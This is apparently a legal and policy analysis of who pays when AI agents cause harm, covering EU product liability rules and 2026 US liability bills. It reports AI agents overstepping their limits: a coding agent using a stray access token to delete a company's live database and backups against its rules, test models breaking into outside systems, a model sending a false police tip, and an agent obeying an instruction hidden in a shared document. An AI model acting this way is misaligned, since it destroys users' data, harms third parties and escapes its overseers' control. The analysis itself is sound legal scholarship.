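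The Directive does not cover most of the harms that agents cause in offices. The European Parliament and Council state in the preamble that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. A rejected job applicant therefore gets no compensation under the Directive, and neither does a tenant who paid too much because of pricing software. In finance, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent and that the Directive does not cover lost money.

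The Directive is more useful when an agent controls physical equipment. If a hotel's heating agent lets a pipe freeze and burst, someone living next door could claim for ruined furniture, but a neighbouring shop could not claim for its stock. The Directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter for agents that people use as companions.

### Software as a product

The Directive covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, which ends the dispute claimants previously faced over whether software was a product. English law may remain narrower, judging by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement.

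However, the Directive does not count information as a product. If a chatbot told someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine, its supplier could argue that the information caused the harm. That argument is much weaker for an agent that deletes a file, because running the software causes the damage. The Directive may therefore be easier to apply to agents than to chatbots.

The Directive also reduces the problem of the divided supply chain. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another firm built it. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If both are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's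 authorised representative in the EU.

The model's developer has a defence if the defect came from the agent's design or from the builder's instructions. For example, the developer might show that the builder gave the agent permission to erase backups. The builder would still be liable to the family. The rules also exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for its defects.

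An organisation that merely uses an agent, like the tax adviser in Januschewsky's example who drafts letters with ChatGPT, is not its manufacturer. But the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and its rules also apply when a business puts such a product into service. A hospital that builds its own agent and uses it on patients could therefore be liable as a manufacturer, although Januschewsky considers makers of self-built tools safe from liability as long as they do not put them on the market.

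### Defects in a system that keeps learning

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider factors including how the supplier presented the product, its foreseeable uses and the effect of "any ability to continue to learn". According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if the product behaves harmfully.

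This weakens the foreseeability argument companies can use in negligence cases. The supplier of the storage agent may say nobody could have predicted that the agent would treat photographs as duplicates, but under the Directive unpredictability alone is not an excuse.

Warnings offer the supplier limited protection as well. It cannot make a defective agent safe by printing "AI can make mistakes" under every message. An outsider's contribution to the damage does not reduce the supplier's liability either. If a criminal hid an instruction in a shared document and the agent obeyed by deleting the photographs, the supplier would still owe the family full compensation, provided the agent's vulnerability made it defective. The family's own carelessness, such as failing to install a safety update, could reduce the amount.

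Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the agent. This requirement helps when two products work as designed but fail together, as in Schnurr's example of an update to one hospital system that makes another less reliable. It helps less when the agent connects to a service that nobody expected it to choose.

Learning also makes proof of a defect in one case less useful in the next. Once a claimant has proved that one product is defective, a court may find that others in the same production series are too. That makes sense for pacemakers from one factory, but two copies of an agent may start out identical and then learn different habits from different users, so a defect in one is weaker evidence of a defect in the other. A claimant could avoid this problem by blaming something the copies share, such as permission to erase files permanently.

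### Control through updates

A manufacturer normally has a defence if a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. If the product is an agent that learns, this defence could cover almost any harm the agent causes, because the harmful behaviour may not have existed on the day of sale.

The Directive removes the defence where the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company. The storage agent runs on its supplier's servers, so the supplier remains liable for what the agent learns there. The Directive does not oblige a manufacturer to issue updates, but one that could have fixed a dangerous fault and did not may have to pay for the resulting harm.

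The same rule fills the AI Act's gap on agents that change themselves, because the manufacturer remains liable for modifications its system learns. If another business substantially modifies the agent outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others, that business also becomes a manufacturer.

Liability is harder to settle when the agent uses outside tools. A manufacturer controls a component supplied by someone else if the manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection. Merely making a connection technically possible does not count as consent. Suppose the storage agent finds a free file-compression service online and corrupts the family's photographs by using it. The agent's supplier would say that it never approved the service. The family could reply that the supplier built an agent to choose its own tools, and that letting it send private photographs to any service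 it found was a defect. The defect argument is stronger because it does not require the family to prove consent.

Liability generally expires ten years after the product reached the market. The period starts again after a substantial modification, but ordinary updates do not extend it. Courts will have to decide when small weekly changes to an agent add up to a substantial modification.

### Getting the evidence

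Unlike the family, the supplier knows what the agent did. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The family might show that the photographs existed on Monday and were gone on Tuesday, and that only the agent had worked on the folder in between. The court could then order the supplier to produce the action log, the agent's instructions and any earlier reports of similar deletions.

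Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must be able to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form. This matters for agents because a family could do little with a raw log of 40,000 machine-written entries. The disclosure duty is a large change in some countries. Reed Smith reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

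The Directive requires the supplier to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it does not itself require anyone to keep a log. It also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If an agent runs inside a hospital's own network, the hospital may hold the log while the patient is suing the supplier.

### When a court presumes a defect

The claimant normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The Directive lets a court presume some of this, but the defendant can always present evidence against it.

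| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The causal link |
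| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The directive's preamble gives an exploding glass bottle as its example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that erases a whole photograph collection when told to remove duplicates is almost as clear a case. Erasing 40 blurred pictures is much less clear, because a person might have done the same.

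The last presumption was written with AI in mind. A claimant does not have to explain how the system works, or why that makes the case hard to prove. If the log records the deletion but not why the agent chose it, the family could show that a defect was likely by pointing to other users who lost files in the same way. The supplier might respond with a record that the mother approved the deletion. This standard is lower than the high degree of probability that many national courts require, but the family still needs some evidence of a defect.

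National laws implementing the Directive may differ on this threshold. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the Directive does not expressly allow countries to vary the threshold. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether they can.

Even with these presumptions, few families would go to court over €1,500. The Directive allows someone to sue on behalf of several injured people where the law permits it, so a consumer organisation could combine the claims of everyone whose photographs the agent deleted.

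### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence could let manufacturers revive much of the unpredictability argument that the preamble appears to reject.

The outcome depends on how the court describes the defect, as foreseeability does in negligence. Perhaps nobody could have found a defect described as a strange chain of reasoning about duplicate folders, but any competent engineer could have found that the agent could erase files permanently without asking. Claimants should therefore describe the defect as the missing safeguard rather than the reasoning that led to the deletion.

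The defence is also weaker when the manufacturer still controls the product after sale, because the relevant period includes the time it has control. Knowledge gained during that time therefore counts. Once researchers have published a way to make agents delete files, a supplier that is still updating its agent can hardly claim that the weakness was undiscoverable.

Countries can drop the defence. Finland has long excluded it and will continue to, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith. A government could also abolish it for a specific category, such as AI agents, if it could justify this in the public interest and notified the European Commission first. That would be reasonable for agents that can injure people, because their makers choose how much unpredictability to accept, but it could also make insurance more expensive or keep some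 useful products off the market.

### What safety to expect of a system that improvises

The public expects a kettle not to give electric shocks, but it is much harder to say what people may expect of an agent they bought because it finds its own way of doing things. That flexibility inevitably leads to some mistakes, and the Directive does not treat every harmful mistake as a defect.

Suppose the storage agent does 10 million clean-ups a year and destroys wanted files in one of every 200,000, causing 50 accidents. If human assistants would have caused 500, the supplier can argue that its agent is safer and therefore not defective. If that argument succeeds, none of the 50 families will be compensated. But if each accident proves a defect, the supplier must compensate all 50, even though its agent caused 450 fewer accidents than human assistants would have.

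The comparison with humans, which Reed and colleagues favour for regulation, fits this law poorly. A car manufacturer cannot excuse a faulty brake by showing that its cars crash less often than others. But software has no individual faulty units as manufactured goods do, since every customer may receive the same code. A court will probably have to judge the design, which is closer to a negligence test than "strict liability" suggests.

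A workable approach would be to separate the agent's freedom to choose from its power to cause permanent damage. People may accept that an agent sorts photographs oddly, but they can reasonably expect it to keep deleted files for 30 days or ask before erasing them, because these safeguards are cheap and hardly reduce its usefulness. Under this test, the storage agent was defective even if its error rate was very low. If the supplier advertises that the agent "needs no supervision", this also raises the level of safety that the public may expect.

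The test would not settle every case. An agent that adjusts a patient's medication cannot always make its actions reversible, and waiting for approval may also cause harm. For such agents, courts will need evidence about error rates and accepted medical practice.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have covered non-contractual claims, including those by companies, for any kind of loss that national law compensates. It could therefore have helped claimants whom the Product Liability Directive excludes.

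Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before the victim sued. If a defendant in a damages claim refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. Once the claimant had established a breach, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI's output, if that was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, this second presumption would have applied only where the link was excessively difficult to prove.

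Under the proposal, a job applicant left off the shortlist by the accounting firm's office agent could have obtained the log and discovered that the firm had ignored the supplier's instructions on human oversight. The applicant would not then have had to prove how better oversight would have changed the agent's ranking. This would have made fault easier to prove, but a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would still have owed nothing for harm its agent caused.

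The Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability rules in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela said in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the proposal but met "big reluctance" from national governments. The two explanations are compatible, and Síkela's suggests that a new proposal would meet the same resistance.

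Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn rules back. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen has also repeatedly called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

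The AI Act does not resolve the complaint about compensation because, as Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate it, points out, its fines punish companies without paying victims. Van Sparrentak is also right that testing exposes a gap. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer may be able to use that defence if an agent escapes from an internal test and damages someone's computer.

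### Liability before the AI Act's duties

The Product Liability Directive starts to apply almost a year before the AI Act's postponed duties for recruitment and other listed high-risk uses. Under the Directive, a breach of a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that the product was defective, but claimants cannot rely on a breach of the postponed duties until those duties apply.

An agent that ranks emergency patients might wrongly send one to the back of the queue. The Act will require such a system to keep logs, and under the preamble to the Directive, a lack of legally required logging is a reason to presume a defect. If the accident happens in March 2027 and there is no log, the patient cannot use that presumption, because the supplier has broken no logging duty under the Act. The supplier also cannot disclose a record that does not exist, so the patient would have to rely on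 an obvious malfunction or on the excessive difficulty of proof.

The patient's lawyers could argue that the public may already expect safeguards that legislators have written into law. The supplier would reply that legislators postponed those requirements. A court could accept logging and human oversight as evidence of what a safe design looks like without treating them as legal duties. That would support the patient's case but would not create a presumption of defectiveness.

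The delay does not affect the family with the missing photographs, because a storage agent is not normally high-risk and the Act will never require it to keep a log. Legislators could help such claimants by requiring action logs for any agent that can permanently delete data or operate physical equipment. If a supplier kept no log, courts would then presume that the agent was defective, whatever purpose the supplier had declared for it.

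## Agents that harmed others in 2026 and the US liability bills

The best-known victims of AI agents in 2026 were companies, which cannot claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive. PocketOS lost its data to an agent it was using, so its contracts largely determine who pays. Models that leading laboratories were testing broke into other companies' systems, and no contract covered that risk. US law gives the companies they broke into no clear route to compensation, and members of Congress proposed two bills in October to change that.

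### The PocketOS deletion

Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an incident in late April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, where programmers try out changes before they go live. It had a problem with a credential and decided to fix it. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database. The backups disappeared with it. The episode took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm anything.

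PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent later listed the principles it had violated. But the token could delete live data, and the cloud platform did not require confirmation. PocketOS could have prevented the loss by keeping the token out of the agent's reach, the cloud provider by requiring confirmation, and the agent's supplier by blocking destructive commands until a person approved them.

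A customer in this position has contracts with its suppliers, so its claim depends mostly on what they promised and whether they capped their liability. Contracts can handle this risk well, because the parties can assign it to whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply and adjust the price. But a small company usually accepts standard terms, which may cap damages at a year's fees.

The car rental businesses have a contract with PocketOS but probably none with the agent's supplier, so their claims would be against PocketOS, which may be the company least able to pay.

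### Intrusions during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had entered outside companies' systems without authorisation, according to the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026).

These victims could not have negotiated a price for the risk, restricted the models' permissions or read the instructions the models were given. Each laboratory was both developer and deployer, and chose the model, the task and the environment. The case is therefore simpler than one in which the developer and deployer are different companies.

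The harm also happened during testing, before any customer used the models. An audit or impact assessment done just before release is too late to prevent such an accident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that Congress should require evaluations during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also wanted companies to preserve a model's written reasoning so that investigators could trace what it did.

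### Why the hacking statute may not apply

According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), someone who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems in this way would clearly commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act's offences depend on a person's state of mind, which makes them harder to apply to an AI agent.

| Offence | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| Obtaining information through unauthorised access | Intentional access |
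| Gaining access in order to defraud | Intent to defraud |
| Sending code that causes damage | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| Causing damage through unauthorised access | Intentional access, but reckless damage |

Cohen and colleagues see the most promise in the last of these. A prosecutor could argue that a laboratory recklessly disregards a known risk if it disables safeguards, tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to outside networks.

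That argument covers only the damage element of the offence. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but someone must also have accessed the computer intentionally, and a laboratory that tried to confine its model did not intend it to enter anyone else's system.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not remove the difficulty, because in both cases the access was deliberate and only the damage was unintended. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court found that car owners had adequately alleged intent when a remote software update caused damage. Porsche had meant the update to reach the cars. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. He had designed the program to enter other people's computers.

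The Ninth Circuit ruled in the Amazon case a day after Cohen and colleagues published their alert, and the ruling could help either side. The court treated a shopping agent as its user's tool, and a laboratory that runs its own test is the user, so the agent's actions could be attributed to the laboratory. But the judges also interpreted the Act narrowly because it is mainly a criminal law, which could help the laboratory.

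A victim can bring a civil claim under the Act, but only for loss caused by a violation, so the victim must still prove intent. President Trump's June 2026 executive order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases of hacking with AI, but it cannot change what a prosecutor has to prove.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, fears that an agent might commit acts for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He describes the gap in criminal law fairly, but a victim may still have a civil claim for negligence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee that state tort law and the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be used to hold AI companies to account. He also urged Congress to make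 developers strictly liable.

### Harm that remains after reasonable care

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk agents pose to third parties. A simple calculation shows why it may not be.

Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outsider a $50,000 loss. If the developer spends $1 per task on checks, the chance falls to 1 in 50,000.

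| | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checks | $0 | $1 million |
| Expected accidents | 100 | 20 |
| Expected harm | $5 million | $1 million |
| Total cost | $5 million | $2 million |

The checks are worthwhile because each dollar spent on them prevents $4 of expected harm. A court applying negligence law would consider a developer careless for omitting them. But a developer that pays for them has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining 20 accidents, so the victims bear the $1 million in losses. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for those losses.

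Both rules give the developer a reason to carry out the checks, because the checks cost $1 million and claims for 80 more accidents would cost more. Strict liability also has other effects.

The choice of liability rule affects which tasks the developer runs. With the checks in place, each task costs society $2: $1 for the checks and $1 in expected harm. Under negligence, the developer pays only for the checks. Suppose that 700,000 of the tasks are worth $5 each to customers and the other 300,000, perhaps routine searches, are worth $1.50 each. Leaving aside other running costs, the developer can profit from all of them under negligence. The low-value tasks earn up to $150,000 after the cost of checks but cause $300,000 of expected harm to outsiders.

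A strictly liable developer would drop those 300,000 tasks, because each would cost it $2 and bring in at most $1.50. Expected accidents would fall from 20 to 14, even though the developer would be no more careful with each task. Negligence law rarely has this effect, because courts ask how carefully someone did something and seldom ask whether doing it that often was worthwhile.

Strict liability also rewards precautions that no court knows about. Suppose the developer's engineers could halve the remaining risk for another 30 cents per task, preventing 50 cents of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would gain by doing it. A developer liable only for negligence might never look for such a measure, because a judge is unlikely to require a precaution that nobody has invented.

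These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to establish in court. That difficulty is an argument for strict liability. In a negligence case, the court has to work out which precautions were worth their cost, but a strictly liable developer makes that calculation itself, using test results the victim has never seen. The victim would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss.

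But strict liability can discourage useful work. Suppose an agent repairs free software that many companies rely on. The repair is worth $1.80 to the customer who ordered it and 50 cents to everyone else, so its total value of $2.30 exceeds its $2 cost. The developer can charge the customer at most $1.80, so it would refuse the job. Victims who expect compensation may also take less care of their own systems, although a court could reduce the damages awarded to a company that kept no backups.

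### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced their bill on 1 October 2026 in a release republished by Targeted News Service. The same day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a report in the Taiwanese press, lists its main provisions:

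- An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable in both ways if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire in hacking offences.

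This would largely solve the problem of intent for developers. A leading laboratory that tests its models' hacking skills can hardly deny knowing about them, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. But that is essentially a negligence standard, so a developer that paid for the checks in the example above would still owe nothing for the 20 remaining accidents.

Hawley described the plan before the announcement, and Roll Call reported that it would make AI companies liable for "reckless" design. Recklessness usually means that someone knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. Unreasonable conduct is a lower standard, because a company can act unreasonably without noticing the risk. That standard is appropriate for compensation but harsh for criminal penalties, and Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison. Congress could require reasonable safeguards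 in civil claims and keep recklessness as the minimum for prosecutions.

The bill also covers only hacking. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A false accusation can harm an innocent person even if the agent submits it through a public form without hacking anything. The PocketOS deletion is a borderline case because the agent used a working token it found among the company's own files.

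### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, published the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Trahan's release describes it as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

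In the example, the CLAIM Act would therefore make the developer pay the remaining $1 million, which the victims would otherwise have to bear. It also goes further than California's AB 316, which still lets a company argue that it was careful.

How much victims gain will depend on which losses the final text covers. American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or property damage. If a company spends $50,000 investigating an intrusion that injured no staff and broke no equipment, a lawyer for the developer would argue that its loss is purely economic. A strict liability law that covered only injury and property damage could leave that company without compensation.

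### Two other models

The AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue within four years. The law firm expects objections about fairness because the bill would cover harm that occurred before its enactment.

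The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a bill for legislators to adopt. It treats developing the most advanced models as an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting with explosives, but only if a model causes catastrophic harm. The victims would not have to prove that the model was defective.

| Proposal | Must the victim show carelessness or a defect? | Harm covered | Who is liable |
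|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes, a lack of reasonable safeguards in a claim against a developer | Hacking | Developers and operators |
| CLAIM Act draft | No need to show carelessness | Harm caused by developers' agents | Developers |
| AI LEAD Act | Depends on the claim | Harm from AI products | Developers, and deployers that misuse or modify a system |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | No | Catastrophes | Developers of the most advanced models |

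The model bill would not help the 20 victims who each lose $50,000. The CLAIM Act would help them most, because it covers a wide range of harms and holds defendants liable even if they took reasonable care.

### The administration's reliance on existing law

The Trump administration supports liability but not new liability rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new regulation. Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that included controls and audits. Trump called the document "morally binding", which means a victim could not enforce it.

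Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that is strict liability, which current law does not generally impose on AI developers. The legal experts Eastland interviewed also said that few precedents establish who must pay for an agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be.

Courts can fill such gaps, and Ohm praised the common law for its flexibility. A judge who has heard the facts of an accident may also write a better rule than a legislator guessing at future accidents. But the process is slow. In the Tesla case, more than six years passed between the crash and the verdict. Laboratories now release new models every few months, so a precedent on what care was reasonable in 2026 might not come until long after developers have abandoned the methods it describes.

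#### Prompt incident reports

On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences for delay. By contrast, Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets reporting deadlines in days, but only for high-risk systems.

Victims need such reports because they may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing its own test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three affected organisations had not detected the activity, as Cohen and colleagues report. Without the transcripts and the decision to publish, those two could not have sued under any standard of liability.

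Stricter liability could make companies less willing to disclose damage done by their agents. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has done $50,000 of damage, and the victim has a one in three chance of finding out without being told. The developer pays $50,000 if it reports the damage, but an average of about $16,700 if it says nothing. For reporting to cost less, the law would have to add a penalty of more than $100,000 for concealment, which would raise the average cost of silence above $50,000. A strict liability bill therefore needs a reporting duty with substantial penalties.

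The penalty should cover missing action logs as well as concealed incidents. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to keep poor records. Negligence and recklessness standards give companies one reason to keep records. Cohen and colleagues advise them to document each decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risk assessment and who approved it, because these records can defeat an accusation of recklessness. The same records could help a victim if they showed that managers had ignored a warning.

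#### The FTC chairman's view

At a Reuters event on 25 September, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and argued that nobody asks what to do about a tool that does what someone tells it to. According to Brinsa, Ferguson also said that when companies claimed a system had escaped their control, audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions. Ferguson wants to use the existing powers of the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, and suggested that its authority over companies that hide data breaches could extend to AI developers.

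Ferguson is right that companies should not be able to blame their software. But whether an agent followed its instructions depends on which instructions are meant. The PocketOS agent deleted the database while carrying out its task, but it broke the company's written rules in doing so. Because an agent may pursue its assigned goal through steps that nobody chose, treating it as a tool can establish who its actions are attributed to without establishing who was at fault.

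Ferguson's record suggests a fairly high bar for liability. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that people could use to generate fake reviews. Ferguson argued that a supplier whose product also has lawful uses breaks the law only if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will misuse it. On the same day, Ferguson backed a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about its AI's abilities. Under that approach, the FTC could act against a supplier that falsely promised its agent never deletes data without approval, but would be less likely to act against an honest supplier whose agent did something unexpected.

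### The case for stricter liability and its difficulties

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. The calculation above supports the case on ordinary conduct, because a company that bears the cost of every accident has a reason to prevent those it can avoid cheaply. This reasoning fits the summer's incidents particularly well, because the laboratories controlled the tests and stood to gain from them, while the victims had no say and no way to protect themselves by contract.

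#### Innovation

Republican senators on the subcommittee mostly worried about competition with China. Joni Ernst said that the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind. Strict liability would raise costs, but in the example it adds $1 to a task worth $5, which would not stop anyone from running it. It would mostly stop tasks that cause more harm than they are worth.

The objection is stronger where risks are unknown. A start-up that cannot estimate its accident rate may be unable to price its product or buy insurance, while a large company can absorb a few years of losses. Legislators could reduce this effect by applying liability first to tests of highly capable models, which only a few wealthy companies conduct.

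#### Defendants that cannot pay

Liability has little effect on a company with no money. If a start-up causes 20 accidents that each do $50,000 of damage and has $300,000 left, it can pay six victims in full, leaving nothing for the other 14. Compulsory insurance could cover losses of that size.

Insurance would not be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, so strict liability alone would give it about 1% of the incentive it should have. For such risks, legislators would need rules that apply before the harm occurs, such as the federal testing programme for advanced AI that Hawley and Senator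 Richard Blumenthal have proposed in another bill.

#### Developers and deployers

A model's behaviour depends on both the company that built it and the customer that uses it. If the developer always pays for harm, the customer has less reason to be careful. Suppose a customer could prevent the last $1 of expected harm per task by spending 20 cents on tighter permissions. Under the CLAIM Act's approach, a customer that does not have to share the damages could save the 20 cents and leave the developer to pay for the accidents. The developer could require tighter permissions in its contract, but it would have to check that thousands of customers complied.

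The AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. This protects victims when the developer is bankrupt, but lets a careless deployer escape liability whenever the developer can pay. The EU's Product Liability Directive is a better model. It lets a victim claim the full amount from either liable company and leaves the two to divide the cost. Courts could base the shares on what each company controlled. A deployer like PocketOS decides where it keeps its tokens, while the supplier decides whether the agent must ask before deleting anything.

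That solution works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. As 葉 notes, users can remove these models' safeguards. A developer strictly liable for everything users do with a published model might stop publishing models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. The law could instead transfer liability to a user who deliberately removes the safeguards, but that user may be anonymous or unable to pay, and the victim would again bear the loss.
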